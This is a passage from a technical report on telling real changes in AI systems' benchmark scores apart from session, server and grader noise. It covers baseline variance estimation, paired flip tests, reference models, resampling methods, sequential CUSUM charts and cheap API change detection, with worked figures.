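The terms can be estimated separately only if the data include more than one template and more than one session. If every session uses the same template, the template effect v_j cannot be separated from μ, and the same is true of the session effect s_t if all the answers come from one session. Zhou sent the five runs of each problem in the same batch job, so those runs cannot measure a session effect, and an error that affected the whole job would have looked like a difference in the model's ability. Zhou acknowledges that drift in the provider's service would violate the paper's assumptions,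 but could not check for it.

### Time and failed sessions

To let errors carry over, the evaluator can replace the independent session effects with

s_t = r·s_(t−1) + e_t, with e_t ~ Normal(0, σ_e²),

where r is the autocorrelation and e_t is the new part of the error. The session effect's standard deviation is then σ_e/√(1 − r²). For a regular rhythm with a period of P sessions, the model adds c·cos(2πt/P) + d·sin(2πt/P) to the log-odds, where c and d set the size and timing of the wave.

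Failed sessions need a separate term because an outage affects items differently from an ordinary session effect. Suppose a session fails with probability ε, and each answer in a failed session is lost and marked wrong with probability q. An item's chance of success in a failed session then falls from p to (1 − q)p. With q = 0.1, an item with a 95 percent chance of success loses 9.5 percentage points, and an item with a 25 percent chance loses 2.5. A negative session effect that lowers the easier item by 9.5 points would lower the harder one by about 16. Item-level marks can therefore help an evaluator tell an outage from a general decline.

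The full model has nine quantities to estimate besides the individual effects: μ, σ_u, σ_v, σ_e, r, c, d, ε and q. Twenty sessions provide enough data to estimate only a few of them precisely.

### The session effect in a 20-session baseline

The evaluator estimates these quantities from a baseline period in which the system did not change. For a system that learns, a developer can guarantee this by testing a frozen copy. The copy's scores have the same server and grading errors as the live system's, but they lack the random scatter that updates add.

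Suppose that 20 baseline sessions of 400 items have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and that independent answers would give 2.45. Independent variances add, so the estimated session effect is

√(2.9² − 2.45²) = 1.55 points.

Subtracting the known part of a variance in this way is an example of the method of moments, which sets a statistic equal to its expected value under the model and solves for the unknown.

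The estimate is very uncertain. For normally distributed scores, 19 times the observed variance divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, which gives a 95 percent interval of

2.9 × √(19/32.85) to 2.9 × √(19/8.91), or 2.2 to 4.2 points,

for the total standard deviation. The interval contains 2.45, so the data are consistent with no session effect at all. Without one, about 11 percent of 20-session baselines would have a standard deviation of 2.9 or more. At the other end, the session effect could be as large as 3.5 points.

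It is also common to miss a real session effect. If the effect is 1.55 points, about one 20-session baseline in five will have a standard deviation below 2.45. The subtraction then gives a negative variance, which most analysts would report as zero. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, warns that the usual likelihood-ratio test also needs adjusting here, because zero is the lowest value a variance can take.

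Item-level marks can make the same 20 scores much more informative. The 2.45-point figure assumes that every item has a 60 percent chance of success. If the marks show instead that half the items have a success rate near 95 percent and half near 25 percent, sampling accounts for only 1.7 points. The estimated session effect then rises to 2.3 points, with an interval of 1.4 to 3.9, which excludes zero.

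### What the uncertainty does to false alarms

If an evaluator scales a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 to the observed standard deviation of 2.9 points, Siegmund's formula gives an average of about 938 sessions between false alarms. That average falls to about 81 sessions if the true standard deviation is 4.2 points and rises to about 6,200 if it is 2.45.

Charts that underestimate the noise produce most of the false alarms, and charts that overestimate it do not offset them. If many evaluators each scaled a chart to their own 20-session baseline, the pooled false-alarm rate would be about one per 400 sessions. A hierarchical model can account for uncertainty in the standard deviation by averaging the false-alarm rate over many plausible values. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) does the equivalent for reliability, computing it from many draws of the variance components instead of a single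 best estimate of each.

The baseline mean is uncertain too. With 20 sessions, its standard error is 2.9/√20, or 0.65 points. If the estimate is too low by that amount, an unchanged system will seem slightly improved, and the run length before a false sign of improvement falls from 938 sessions to about 170.

The table shows how a longer baseline would help if the observed standard deviation stayed at 2.9 points.

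| Baseline sessions | 95% interval, total SD | 95% interval, session effect | Sessions to a false alarm at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 to 4.2 points | 0 to 3.5 points | 81 |
| 52 | 2.4 to 3.6 points | 0 to 2.6 points | 187 |
| 100 | 2.5 to 3.4 points | 0.7 to 2.3 points | 284 |

Even a year of weekly sessions does not settle whether there is a session effect, but more items would help. With 1,600 items, sampling noise falls to 1.2 points. If a 20-session baseline then gave an estimated session effect of 1.55 points, the range around that estimate would be about 0.9 to 2.6. But the true total standard deviation could still be 46 percent above its estimate, because that percentage depends only on the number of sessions, and the chart might still give a false alarm every 81 sessions.

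A cautious evaluator can instead scale the chart to the upper limit for the standard deviation, 4.2 points. The run length then stays at 938 or more as long as the true standard deviation is no higher than 4.2, but if it is 2.9, the average delay in detecting a 2.9-point gain rises from about 10 sessions to 25.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists faced a similar problem with exams, where a mark depends on the questions, the examiner and the day as well as on the student. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory for this purpose in a 1972 book. A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates how much variance each source contributes. A decision study, or D-study, then uses those components to predict the precision of other designs. For the average of T sessions on the same n items,

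variance = σ_session²/T + σ_sampling²/(nT),

where σ_session² is the variance of the session effect in squared points and σ_sampling² is the average sampling variance of a single mark. Only more sessions shrink the first term.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same argument about language model judges. Its model has terms for the system, the item, the judge and the run. A judge's bias towards one system affects every item, so only adding judges can average it out. The paper runs each combination three times because a single run cannot separate random variation from a particular judge's reaction to a particular answer.

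Judges were the largest source of variance when Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judge models rated 141 responses from four systems. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the average rating, and disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7 percent. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than half a percent. The D-study predicted that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much and reduce the standard error by another 5 percent.

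*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven language models score the same texts. On average across the qualities they rated, differences between the texts accounted for 34.4 percent of the variance in scores. The rest came from differences between the models, either in how strictly they scored overall or in how they scored particular texts.

These percentages don't transfer directly to a monitor. If the same judge marks every session, its strictness cancels when the evaluator compares sessions, so the largest component in Messing's study drops out. If the provider updates the judge, the difference in strictness affects the comparison all at once. A monitor needs the component for sessions, but Messing's model has no term for it. Repeating queries doesn't automatically provide one. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), an audit of the brands that models recommend, treats repetition as a possible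 source of variance in its design, but the components it reports come from a simpler model with one term for each pairing of model and prompt. An error shared by all the queries in one round would therefore end up in the residual.

Messing estimates the variance components by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variances that make the data most probable after allowing for the fact that the averages are also estimated. When every judge scores every item, as in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, REML gives the same answer as the method of moments. REML is more useful when some sessions are incomplete.

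### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has developed a Bayesian version of this approach. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) fits hierarchical models to evaluation results and uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method, to find the range of values that the data support. The software, documented on the institute's *HiBayES* site, reads logs from Inspect, the institute's testing framework.

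One of their data sets came from GAIA, a benchmark for agents. Four language models attempted 165 tasks, usually ten times at each level of reasoning effort, producing 11,650 results. The success rate on most tasks was either 0 or 100 percent. A beta-binomial model scored better than a binomial one on an estimate of how well each would predict new data. Here the Beta distribution described how success rates vary between tasks, not between sessions as in the model above.

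The size of that advantage may depend partly on the priors. The binomial model also had a term for each task, but its prior strongly favoured a standard deviation below about 1 on the log-odds scale. Items with success rates of 95 and 25 percent have a standard deviation of 2.0 on that scale, which the prior almost rules out. Priors matter even more for a session effect, because there are few sessions. For several other effects, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that puts 95 percent of its weight on standard deviations below 0.2. Applied to sessions, it would favour effects below about 5 percentage points on items with a 60 percent success rate, which seems reasonable for ordinary noise but too narrow for outages.

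Their rule for declaring two systems equivalent is less suitable for monitoring, because with little data it would often lead to the conclusion that nothing had changed. The rule requires only that one system's interval lie entirely inside the other's. A system that solves 12 of 20 items has a 95 percent interval of roughly 39 to 78 percent, and one that solves 1,400 of 2,000 has an interval of 68 to 72 percent. The second interval lies inside the first, but the true success rates could easily differ by ten points.

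The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* extends the approach to graders, with a framework that assesses a language model judge's reliability in the same analysis that answers the main research question. Luettgau and colleagues mention that a statistical model could be used to compare runs separated in time, but none of their worked examples includes a session effect. Adding one would take a single extra term, but an evaluator would still need enough sessions to estimate it.

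### When the baseline misleads

A baseline can be too short to show a regular pattern. Suppose an evaluator tests daily and scores are two points lower at weekends. A 20-day baseline that starts on a Monday contains only five weekend days. With sampling noise of 2.45 points, the difference between weekend and weekday averages has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the difference would usually not be significant. Twelve weeks of daily tests would cut the standard error to 0.6 points. Even the GPT-4o physics series, which ran for almost three months, gave only weak evidence of a weekly pattern.

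A real change during the baseline causes larger errors. If a system gains four points halfway through 20 sessions, the observed standard deviation rises from 2.9 to about 3.6 points, and the estimated session effect rises from 1.55 to 2.6. The baseline average is also two points below the system's new level. A CUSUM with these settings would therefore signal an improvement after about 38 further sessions on average, even though the system had not changed since the baseline. Comparing the two halves of the baseline beforehand would probably reveal a four-point gain but would often miss a two-point gain, because the difference between the halves has a standard error of 1.3 points.

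The autoregressive term causes problems when r is close to 1, because the session effect is then nearly a random walk, which need not return to zero. Suppose a learning system improves by 0.1 points a week, or about five points a year. A random walk with weekly steps of only 0.7 points typically moves about as far in a year, so the fitted model can attribute all of the growth to session effects and leave μ unchanged. AI Stupid Level's running means can absorb a decline in much the same way. If r is instead 0.5 and the session effect has a standard deviation of 1.55 points, a lasting five-point rise is much too large for session effects to explain.

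Comparing models by how well they predict new scores does not prevent this, because a random walk can follow gradual growth closely. Stanford AIMS Lab advises choosing a model by its effect on the conclusion rather than by its fit alone. For a monitor, that means estimating r on a frozen copy, fixing its value before monitoring begins, and giving growth its own term in the model.

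## Which ways of running and resampling the probes separate a change from noise?

Comparing two sessions item by item cancels differences in difficulty between questions, but not errors that affect the whole session. To deal with those, the evaluator needs several sessions or a second model for comparison.

### Counting the items that flip

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) test whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. They use a version of McNemar's test (1947), which counts only the items whose marks changed.

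Suppose a system's score on 100 items falls from 60 to 52:

| | Right in session 2 | Wrong in session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in session 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong in session 1 | 2 | 38 |

Twelve items flipped, and ten of them went from right to wrong. If the system has not changed, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. Twelve coins can land in 4,096 ways, of which 66 give exactly ten heads, 12 give eleven and 1 gives twelve. The chance of at least ten flips in the bad direction is therefore

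(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.019.

A test that treated the two scores as independent would give 0.13 for the same data. McNemar's test is "exact" here because it counts outcomes instead of using a normal curve, and "one-sided" because it tests only for a decline. To test for an improvement, the evaluator counts the flips from wrong to right instead. The coin comparison also holds when the model samples its answers, because an item with success rate p flips in each direction with probability p(1 − p).

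If a share f of the n items flips when nothing has changed, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about √(f/n). With 12 percent of items flipping, that is 3.5 points for 100 items and 1.7 for 400. A 400-item probe set would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true drop of about 4.3 points at the 5 percent level.

Kübler and colleagues first checked the test on Llama 3.1 8B by changing only things that should not affect accuracy, such as the type or number of GPUs. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of the 25,282 marks flipped, but the flips roughly balanced and the test found no decline. When they repeated the same command, 331 marks flipped, all but three on competition mathematics.

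In one test of compressed models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stored its key-value cache (its working memory of the text so far) at 8 bits per number. Accuracy fell from 57.15 to 56.87 percent over 20,282 questions, as 453 answers changed from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right. The p-value was 0.025, and the paper bases its claim that its method can detect drops of 0.3 percent on this result.

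The p-value of 0.025 is weaker evidence for that claim than it would be from a single test. The paper combines the results from different benchmarks in three ways and reports a decline if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. For this model, they were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. The paper also tested 13 compressed variants, which makes it more likely that at least one would have a low p-value by chance. By the formula above, even a test with 20,282 questions would detect a true drop of this size only about 64 percent of the time.

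### Dropping items that rarely flip

Items that always get the same mark cost money and add nothing to McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing them. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found 5,604 questions whose marks never changed. Without those questions, the test set was little more than half as long but still contained 89 percent of the flips caused by the 8-bit cache. (The paper gives the number of remaining questions as 6,807, although subtracting 5,604 from 12,032 leaves 6,428.)

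The advice works for detecting small, general declines, but it is risky when monitoring for new abilities, because a new ability would show up on tasks that the system has failed ten times out of ten. If only improvements matter, an evaluator can safely drop some of the tasks that the system always solves, but should keep the ones it always fails.

### A significant difference without a change

McNemar's test assumes that the flips are independent. A slow server or a stricter grader pushes many of them in the same direction, so the test shows a decline even though the system has not changed.

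This example again uses the 400-item probe set, with a 60 percent chance of success on every item and a session effect of 1.5 points. The table shows how often a paired test at the 5 percent level would falsely report a decline between two single sessions. When each item has several answers per session, the test compares the item's average mark in one session with its average in the other.

| Answers per item | SD of the difference, sampling only | True SD of the difference | False positives |
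|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 points | 4.06 points | 8% |
| 10 | 1.10 points | 2.39 points | 23% |
| 100 | 0.35 points | 2.15 points | 40% |

Collecting more answers makes the test more sensitive to any difference between the two sessions, including a different server. A test that can detect a 0.3-point drop in accuracy caused by a change in the model can also detect a drop of that size caused by different conditions in the two sessions. Kübler and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware and could check the effect of changing it, which a customer of a commercial provider usually can't do.

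*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own results. Some of the agent set-ups it compares ran at least a day apart, on a service that gives no permanent version number for its model. The paper matched the runs by task, user language and several other features, but notes that this cannot remove drift that affects a whole period.

### Several sessions on each side

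Running several sessions before a suspected change and several after lets the evaluator compare the difference between the two groups with the variation within each. A single session on each side gives no information about how much sessions normally differ.

When answers within a session share a conversation history, the number of sessions matters more than the number of answers. For tests that repeat the same run, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore treats the session or run as the experimental unit, and calls it pseudoreplication to analyse single answers as if they were independent participants. The same reasoning applies to answers that share a server or a grader.

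In the 400-item example, running five sessions on each side gives the difference in scores a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A lasting five-point decline then has about an 80 percent chance of being significant in a t-test on the session scores. Running one session on each side with five answers per item uses the same number of answers, but the standard deviation is 2.6 points.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) shows how misleading one session can be. The original study tested an agent once on 20 games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and nine later runs repeated the test with the same harness. The original score of 53.56 was 5.03 points above the average of all ten runs. The reruns happened the following month, so an unannounced change by the provider may explain part of the gap. The study's main conclusion still holds because the agent had started at 20.38 and every rerun scored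 well above that. But someone looking for a five-point change could easily have mistaken the drop from the first score for a real decline.

### When to run the sessions

If all the sessions before a change run on weekdays and all those after it run on weekends, a weekly cycle in server traffic will look like a change in the system. Choosing the hour and day of the week at random for every session makes this mismatch unlikely. The cycle's effect then becomes noise that averages out over sessions.

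Using the same time slots before and after the change removes more noise. The evaluator can draw five slots at random, such as Monday at 3 a.m. and Thursday at 5 p.m. Running every session in a single slot would also cancel a stable daily or weekly pattern in the scores, but the result might not hold at other hours.

Running sessions at random times cannot remove the effect of a slow drift, because every "before" session still comes earlier than every "after" session. If both versions of a system are available, the evaluator can avoid this problem by running them on the same days in random order. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) includes a control of this kind, in which a model ran under two configurations within a single day with the same model name, opponent, random seeds and scoring. A change between days therefore cannot explain the difference between the two results.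 The paper's comparison with older, published results is harder to interpret, because both the configuration and the period had changed.

### Rotating the templates

A fixed panel of prompt templates keeps the average template effect the same in every session, but each item always appears in the same wording. Rotation gives every item every wording in turn:

| Session | Items 1–100 | Items 101–200 | Items 201–300 | Items 301–400 |
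|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

Each template covers a quarter of the items in every session, so a template that is hard for all items lowers every session's score by the same amount. Some items suit one template better than another, which adds a little noise within each four-session cycle, but comparing complete cycles cancels these effects. Four or eight sessions on each side of a change therefore work better than five.

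Rotation also helps explain a change. If a score rises by four points because replies in template A have become easier to parse, that template's average will rise by 16 points and the others will stay the same. A real gain in ability would normally raise all four averages.

### A frozen reference model

An evaluator can also measure session effects by giving the same items to a second, unchanging model in every session, with the same harness and grader. If both models' scores fall by three points, the likely cause is something the two runs share.

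Let σ_s² be the variance of the session effect and σ_e² the sampling variance of one model's session score. The live system's score has a variance of σ_s² + σ_e². Subtracting the reference model's score removes the session effect but adds the reference model's own sampling noise, so the variance of the difference is 2σ_e² if both models are equally noisy. Subtraction therefore reduces the variance only when σ_s² is larger than σ_e².

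The table uses the 400-item probe set with a session effect of 1.5 points that affects both models equally.

| Answers per item, each model | Live score alone | Live minus reference | Live minus weighted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.87 points | 3.46 points | 2.76 points |
| 3 | 2.06 points | 2.00 points | 1.75 points |
| 10 | 1.69 points | 1.10 points | 1.04 points |
| 100 | 1.52 points | 0.35 points | 0.34 points |

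With one answer per item, plain subtraction makes the monitor worse. With ten, it removes about a third of the noise. The last column subtracts only a fraction of the reference model's deviation from its own baseline. The best fraction is

w = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_e²),

which is 0.27 with one answer per item and 0.79 with ten. The weighted version is never noisier than the live score alone, provided that the evaluator has good estimates of the two variances.

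Using a reference model doubles the number of answers to collect. With ten answers per item from each model, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.10 points. Collecting all 20 answers per item from the live system gives 1.60 points in one session, or 1.19 when averaged over two separate sessions of ten. Using two sessions is almost as good as using a reference model if session effects are independent, but much worse if they last. A server fault that continues for a month affects both sessions, while subtracting the reference model's score still removes its effect.

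A reference model cancels only the errors it shares with the live system. An open model on the evaluator's own computer shares the harness and the grader, but not the provider's servers. An older model from the same provider may share the servers, but the provider can retire or alter it. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) found drift in the output of a model with a dated version name, even though the requests were byte-identical and all recorded metadata stayed the same. A developer can do better by keeping a frozen copy of the live system and running it on the same machines.

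The reference model should also score in the middle of the scale, because an ordinary session effect will hardly change the score of a model that solves nearly every item or almost none. Alternating requests between the two models helps too, because a fault that lasts ten minutes then affects both.

Regrading stored answers can show whether the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* keeps a fixed set of human-labeled items and has the judge model score them again during monitoring. The live system does not affect those items, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. For a probe set, the evaluator can save a few hundred old replies and regrade them in every session.

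### Dividing a budget

Suppose that each session has N answers in total, that starting a session costs c_s and that each answer costs c_a. Using the variance components from a baseline, let σ_s² be the session variance and σ_w² the average sampling variance of a single mark. As in a D-study, the average of S sessions has a variance of

σ_s²/S + σ_w²/(N·S),

and the total cost is S(c_s + N·c_a). For a given budget, the variance is lowest when

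N = √( (σ_w²/σ_s²) × (c_s/c_a) ).

In the running example, σ_w² is 0.24 and σ_s² is 0.000225, so N is about 33 × √(c_s/c_a). The best session size is about 330 answers if starting a session costs as much as 100 answers, and about 1,030 if it costs as much as 1,000. If starting a session costs almost nothing, many small sessions are better than a few large ones.

The formula assumes that the evaluator can add sessions freely and that errors are independent across sessions. An evaluator limited to one session a week may want more answers in each, since the alternative is to wait for more sessions.

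The evaluator must also decide whether to get those answers from many items or from repeated attempts at a few. For a comparison on fixed items, 400 items with one answer each are about as precise as 100 similar items with four answers each. The larger set is better because its result is more likely to hold for other items.

Good items can be expensive, though. Zhou derived a rule for the number of answers per item, R, when the aim is to estimate performance on new problems:

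R = √( (sampling variance / item variance) × (cost of an item / cost of an answer) ).

For Zhou's programming problems, this comes to 0.53 times the square root of the cost ratio. If a problem costs as much as 100 answers, the best R is about five. Further repetition achieves little, since for the median model even unlimited answers would narrow the confidence interval by only 14 percent compared with a single run. A monitor that runs every question once a week has five answers to each after five weeks, so this aim gives no reason to repeat questions within a session.

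Messing reached a similar order of priorities for MMLU. With a fixed number of calls to the model, the best plan used all 200 available questions before adding prompt wordings. This roughly halved the error compared with less efficient plans, such as asking every question three times in the same words. For a monitor, adding sessions should come first, because session effects don't cancel the way item difficulty does.

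### Resampling whole sessions

Bootstrap samples have to contain the same kinds of shared error as the original data. If an evaluator resamples single answers instead of whole sessions, the session effect averages out and the confidence interval becomes too narrow.

A cluster bootstrap redraws whole groups instead. To compare five sessions before a change with five after it, the evaluator

1. draws five sessions from the first group, with repeats, and keeps all the answers in each;
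2. does the same with the second group;
3. calculates the difference between the two averages;
4. repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

If the result should also apply to new questions, each repetition resamples the questions too, using the same sample for both groups. Zhou compared models this way, resampling one set of problems for all models and then resampling the runs within each problem. In the ranking of 16 models, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs were too close to separate.

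The cluster bootstrap needs more than a few sessions. With five sessions on each side of the comparison, its nominal 95 percent interval contains the true difference only about 88 percent of the time. A t-interval on the ten session scores avoids that error if the scores are roughly normal.

Redrawing single sessions also destroys any correlation between one week and the next. A moving-block bootstrap preserves most of it by drawing blocks of consecutive sessions. For 52 weekly scores and blocks of five, the evaluator lists the 48 possible blocks (weeks 1–5, weeks 2–6 and so on), draws 11 of them, allowing repeats, then joins them and cuts the result to 52 weeks.

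If successive weekly scores have a correlation of 0.5, resampling single weeks makes the standard error of the yearly average about 42 percent too small. Resampling blocks of five weeks reduces the shortfall to about 14 percent, and blocks of ten weeks reduce it to about 7 percent. Longer blocks also make the estimate more erratic, because a year contains only five separate ten-week blocks. Blocks should not cross the date of a suspected change. If the correlation comes from model updates, it makes more sense to resample whole model versions, each with all its sessions.

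### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how often chance alone would divide the sessions into two groups as different as the observed ones. Suppose the scores average 60 before a change (57, 59, 60, 61 and 63) and 65 after it (62, 64, 65, 66 and 68).

If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten scores to label "after". Only two of them, the observed division and the one that swaps 62 and 63, give a difference of at least five points, so the one-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008.

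The method does not assume a normal curve or a known standard deviation, but the number of sessions limits how small the p-value can be.

| Sessions on each side | Possible arrangements | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0003 |

Two sessions on each side cannot give a significant result at the 5 percent level, however many items they contain. Correcting for 50 systems or 50 possible dates requires about seven sessions on each side.

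Shuffling works only if the sessions are interchangeable when nothing has changed. That is a reasonable assumption when the evaluator has run two versions in random order, but less so for scores from successive weeks. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring sessions, the five-against-five test would produce a false positive roughly 15 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

The evaluator also has to choose the date of the suspected change without looking at the scores. A CUSUM alarm estimates when a change began, but testing that date with the scores that set off the alarm uses the same evidence twice. Fresh sessions after the alarm avoid this. (Repeating the test after every new session causes a further problem, which requires sequential methods.)

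### Signals with less noise

An evaluator who only needs to know whether a model has changed can use more sensitive signals than its score. One is the set of log probabilities that a service returns for the letter "x". Chauvin and colleagues used their test of these values to monitor 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months.

For each service, they compared the average log probabilities from the latest 24 requests with those from the previous 24. They reported a change only if the difference was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that service. They set the threshold this high because they made many comparisons and knew little about the noise. Their data cover 42.8 service-years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. Even if the differences had followed a normal curve, a three-standard-deviation rule would have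 produced about 500 false alarms.

The stricter rule found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. Chauvin and colleagues could not confirm them. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. One of the two that declined, Nebius AI, did say it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that works without log probabilities. It looks for "border inputs", short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, the service sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the service then returns only one of them.

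The temperature formula explains why this is so sensitive. If a change puts one of two tied tokens ahead by 0.05 before the temperature is applied, its probability becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−0.05/T)).

At T = 1 that is 51 percent, which is almost impossible to distinguish from a tie. At T = 0.01 it is 99 percent. If one token already has a clear lead, a low temperature hides small changes instead.

To find border inputs, the researchers sent many one-token prompts three times each and kept those that gave more than one answer. They found at least one border input for 78 percent of the 131 services they tried. Monitoring then took only three requests for each of five prompts. In tests on modified open models, the method was nearly as accurate as log-probability tracking and cost about a thirtieth as much as the cheapest comparable method that also uses only the output text.

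Daily monitoring of 53 services over 23 days found eight lasting changes. The clearest confirmation came from the provider Together AI, whose public record shows that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

Like log-probability tracking, this method reacts to new hardware and software and cannot show whether the system's abilities have changed. One of Chauvin and colleagues' 37 detections was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens, because the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the method as a cheap first check to decide when to run more thorough tests.

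This check can also miss the most important changes in a system that learns. An agent that saves notes to memory may gain a new ability while the underlying model stays the same. A test that sends the letter "x" to the model without the memory will not detect the new ability.

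## Which sequential tests keep their false-alarm rate when scores are not independent and Gaussian?

The standard CUSUM keeps its published false-alarm rate only if scores are independent and Gaussian with a known standard deviation. Several other sequential tests drop one or more of these assumptions but usually detect changes more slowly. The table gives rough delays for detecting a lasting change of 4.9 points, which is one standard deviation on the example probe set. The standard CUSUM takes about 10 sessions to detect this change and gives a false alarm about once every 930 sessions.

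| Test | Can do without | Still needs | Sessions to detect 4.9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with bootstrap limits | A normal curve | Independent sessions, a long and typical baseline | About 10 |
| Rank-based CUSUM | A normal curve, a known standard deviation | Independent sessions, symmetric noise, a known median | About 11 |
| CUSUM on clipped scores | Normal tails | Independent sessions, a known standard deviation | About 12 |
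| CUSUM scaled by long-run variance | Independence | A good estimate of the correlation | About 28 with an autocorrelation of 0.5 |
| CUSUM with a 2-point tolerance | An exactly constant baseline | The other CUSUM assumptions | About 27 |
| E-detector (a repeated bet against "no change") | A normal curve, a known standard deviation, full independence | Limits on the score, and a mean that past scores cannot predict | About 60, or 25 with clipping |

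### Limits drawn from past scores

If the noise is skewed or heavy-tailed, a CUSUM's true run length can be much shorter or much longer than the tables indicate. Chatterjee and Qiu (2009), in *Distribution-Free Cumulative Sum Control Charts Using Bootstrap-Based Control Limits*, replace the tables with simulations. They draw artificial series from a smoothed version of the baseline scores, run a CUSUM on each, and adjust the limits until the average run length matches the target.

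The chart's limit depends on how many sessions have passed since the sum was last zero, because the sum is usually smaller after two sessions than after twenty. The method records how large the sum tends to be after each number of sessions and sets a separate limit for each, up to a maximum number. Results were fairly stable for maximums between 20 and 50.

The simulations can only reproduce what the baseline contains. A short baseline often includes no outages, in which case limits based on it don't account for them. The method also assumes that sessions are independent.

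### Ranks and clipping

A rank-based CUSUM uses only the direction of each deviation and how its size compares with earlier ones. Lombard and van Zyl (2017), in *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs*, give a version that works without a baseline period, provided that the evaluator knows the median score of the unchanged system. For session i, let s be +1 or −1 depending on whether the score is above or below that median. Let r be the rank of the deviation's size among the first i deviations. The CUSUM then adds

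ξ = s × r × √( 6 / ((2i + 1)(i + 1)) )

in place of z. If the first four deviations are +3, −1, +2 and −17 points, the last one has rank 4 and ξ is −1.46. A deviation of −4 would have given the same value. However bad a session is, ξ never falls below −√3, or −1.73, so an outage cannot set off the alarm by itself.

When the noise is normal, this chart performs like an ordinary CUSUM applied to a shift 2 percent smaller. When the noise is heavy-tailed, following a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, it performs as if the shift were 37 percent larger, because rare extremes no longer obscure the signal.

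But these charts keep their false-alarm rate only if the noise is symmetric. In simulations by Lombard and van Zyl, charts designed to run for an average of 500 sessions before a false alarm ran for an average of only 113 to 149 once the noise became moderately skewed, although its mean had not changed. Outages are a likely cause of skew, since they mostly push scores down. The theory also assumes that no two deviations are exactly equal, but ties are common when scores are based on 30 items.

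Clipping, a simpler method, replaces any z above 2 with 2 and any z below −2 with −2. A score five standard deviations low then adds 1.5 to the sum for declines instead of 4.5, and an outage alone must last four sessions to raise the sum from zero past h = 5.

Suppose again that 5 percent of sessions are four standard deviations low. By a rough calculation, clipping lengthens the time between false alarms from about 50 sessions to about 300, and delays detection of a real decline of one standard deviation by about two sessions. The time between false alarms is still well below 930 sessions because frequent outages lower the average score, and clipping only reduces that effect.

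### Correlated sessions

If successive scores have an autocorrelation of 0.5, the long-run variance is three times the variance of a single score. Dividing scores by the square root of the long-run variance, instead of by the ordinary standard deviation, brings the false-alarm rate roughly back to its target. But this larger divisor shrinks a change of one ordinary standard deviation to 0.58 units, and the average delay in detecting it rises from about 10 sessions to about 28. A smaller allowance, with the threshold adjusted to match, reduces the delay to about 25.

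An evaluator can instead predict each score from the last one and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors, or residuals. If the evaluator uses the correct autocorrelation r, the residuals are independent. A lasting change produces one large residual followed by smaller ones, because each later prediction already includes part of the change. With r = 0.5, each later residual shifts by half the change, which is again 0.58 of the residuals' standard deviation. The two methods are therefore about equally slow. Correlated scores contain less information about a lasting change than independent scores do, and rescaling cannot recover the missing information.

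Both methods need a good estimate of the correlation. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, estimates the long-run variance from blocks of m consecutive scores. He subtracts each block's total from the next block's total, squares the difference, divides by 2m and averages the results. The subtraction removes most of the effect of slow drift in the true level.

Heinrichs bases the block length on the cube root of the number of observations, which suggests blocks of about four scores for a year of weekly scores. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the long-run variance is 3 times the single-score variance, but blocks this short give an estimate that averages only 1.6 times. A CUSUM scaled to that estimate would give a false alarm about every 110 sessions. Blocks of ten would raise the average estimate to 2.4 times, but a year contains only five such blocks, so the estimate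 would be very noisy.

### Ignoring small changes

With enough data, a test will detect any change, however trivial. Heinrichs gives the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 95 to 94.99 percent. He argues that retraining or replacing a model is worth the expense only if its quality has changed by more than a stated tolerance. A tolerance prevents many needless reassessments of a learning system whose score shifts by a point or two with every harmless update.

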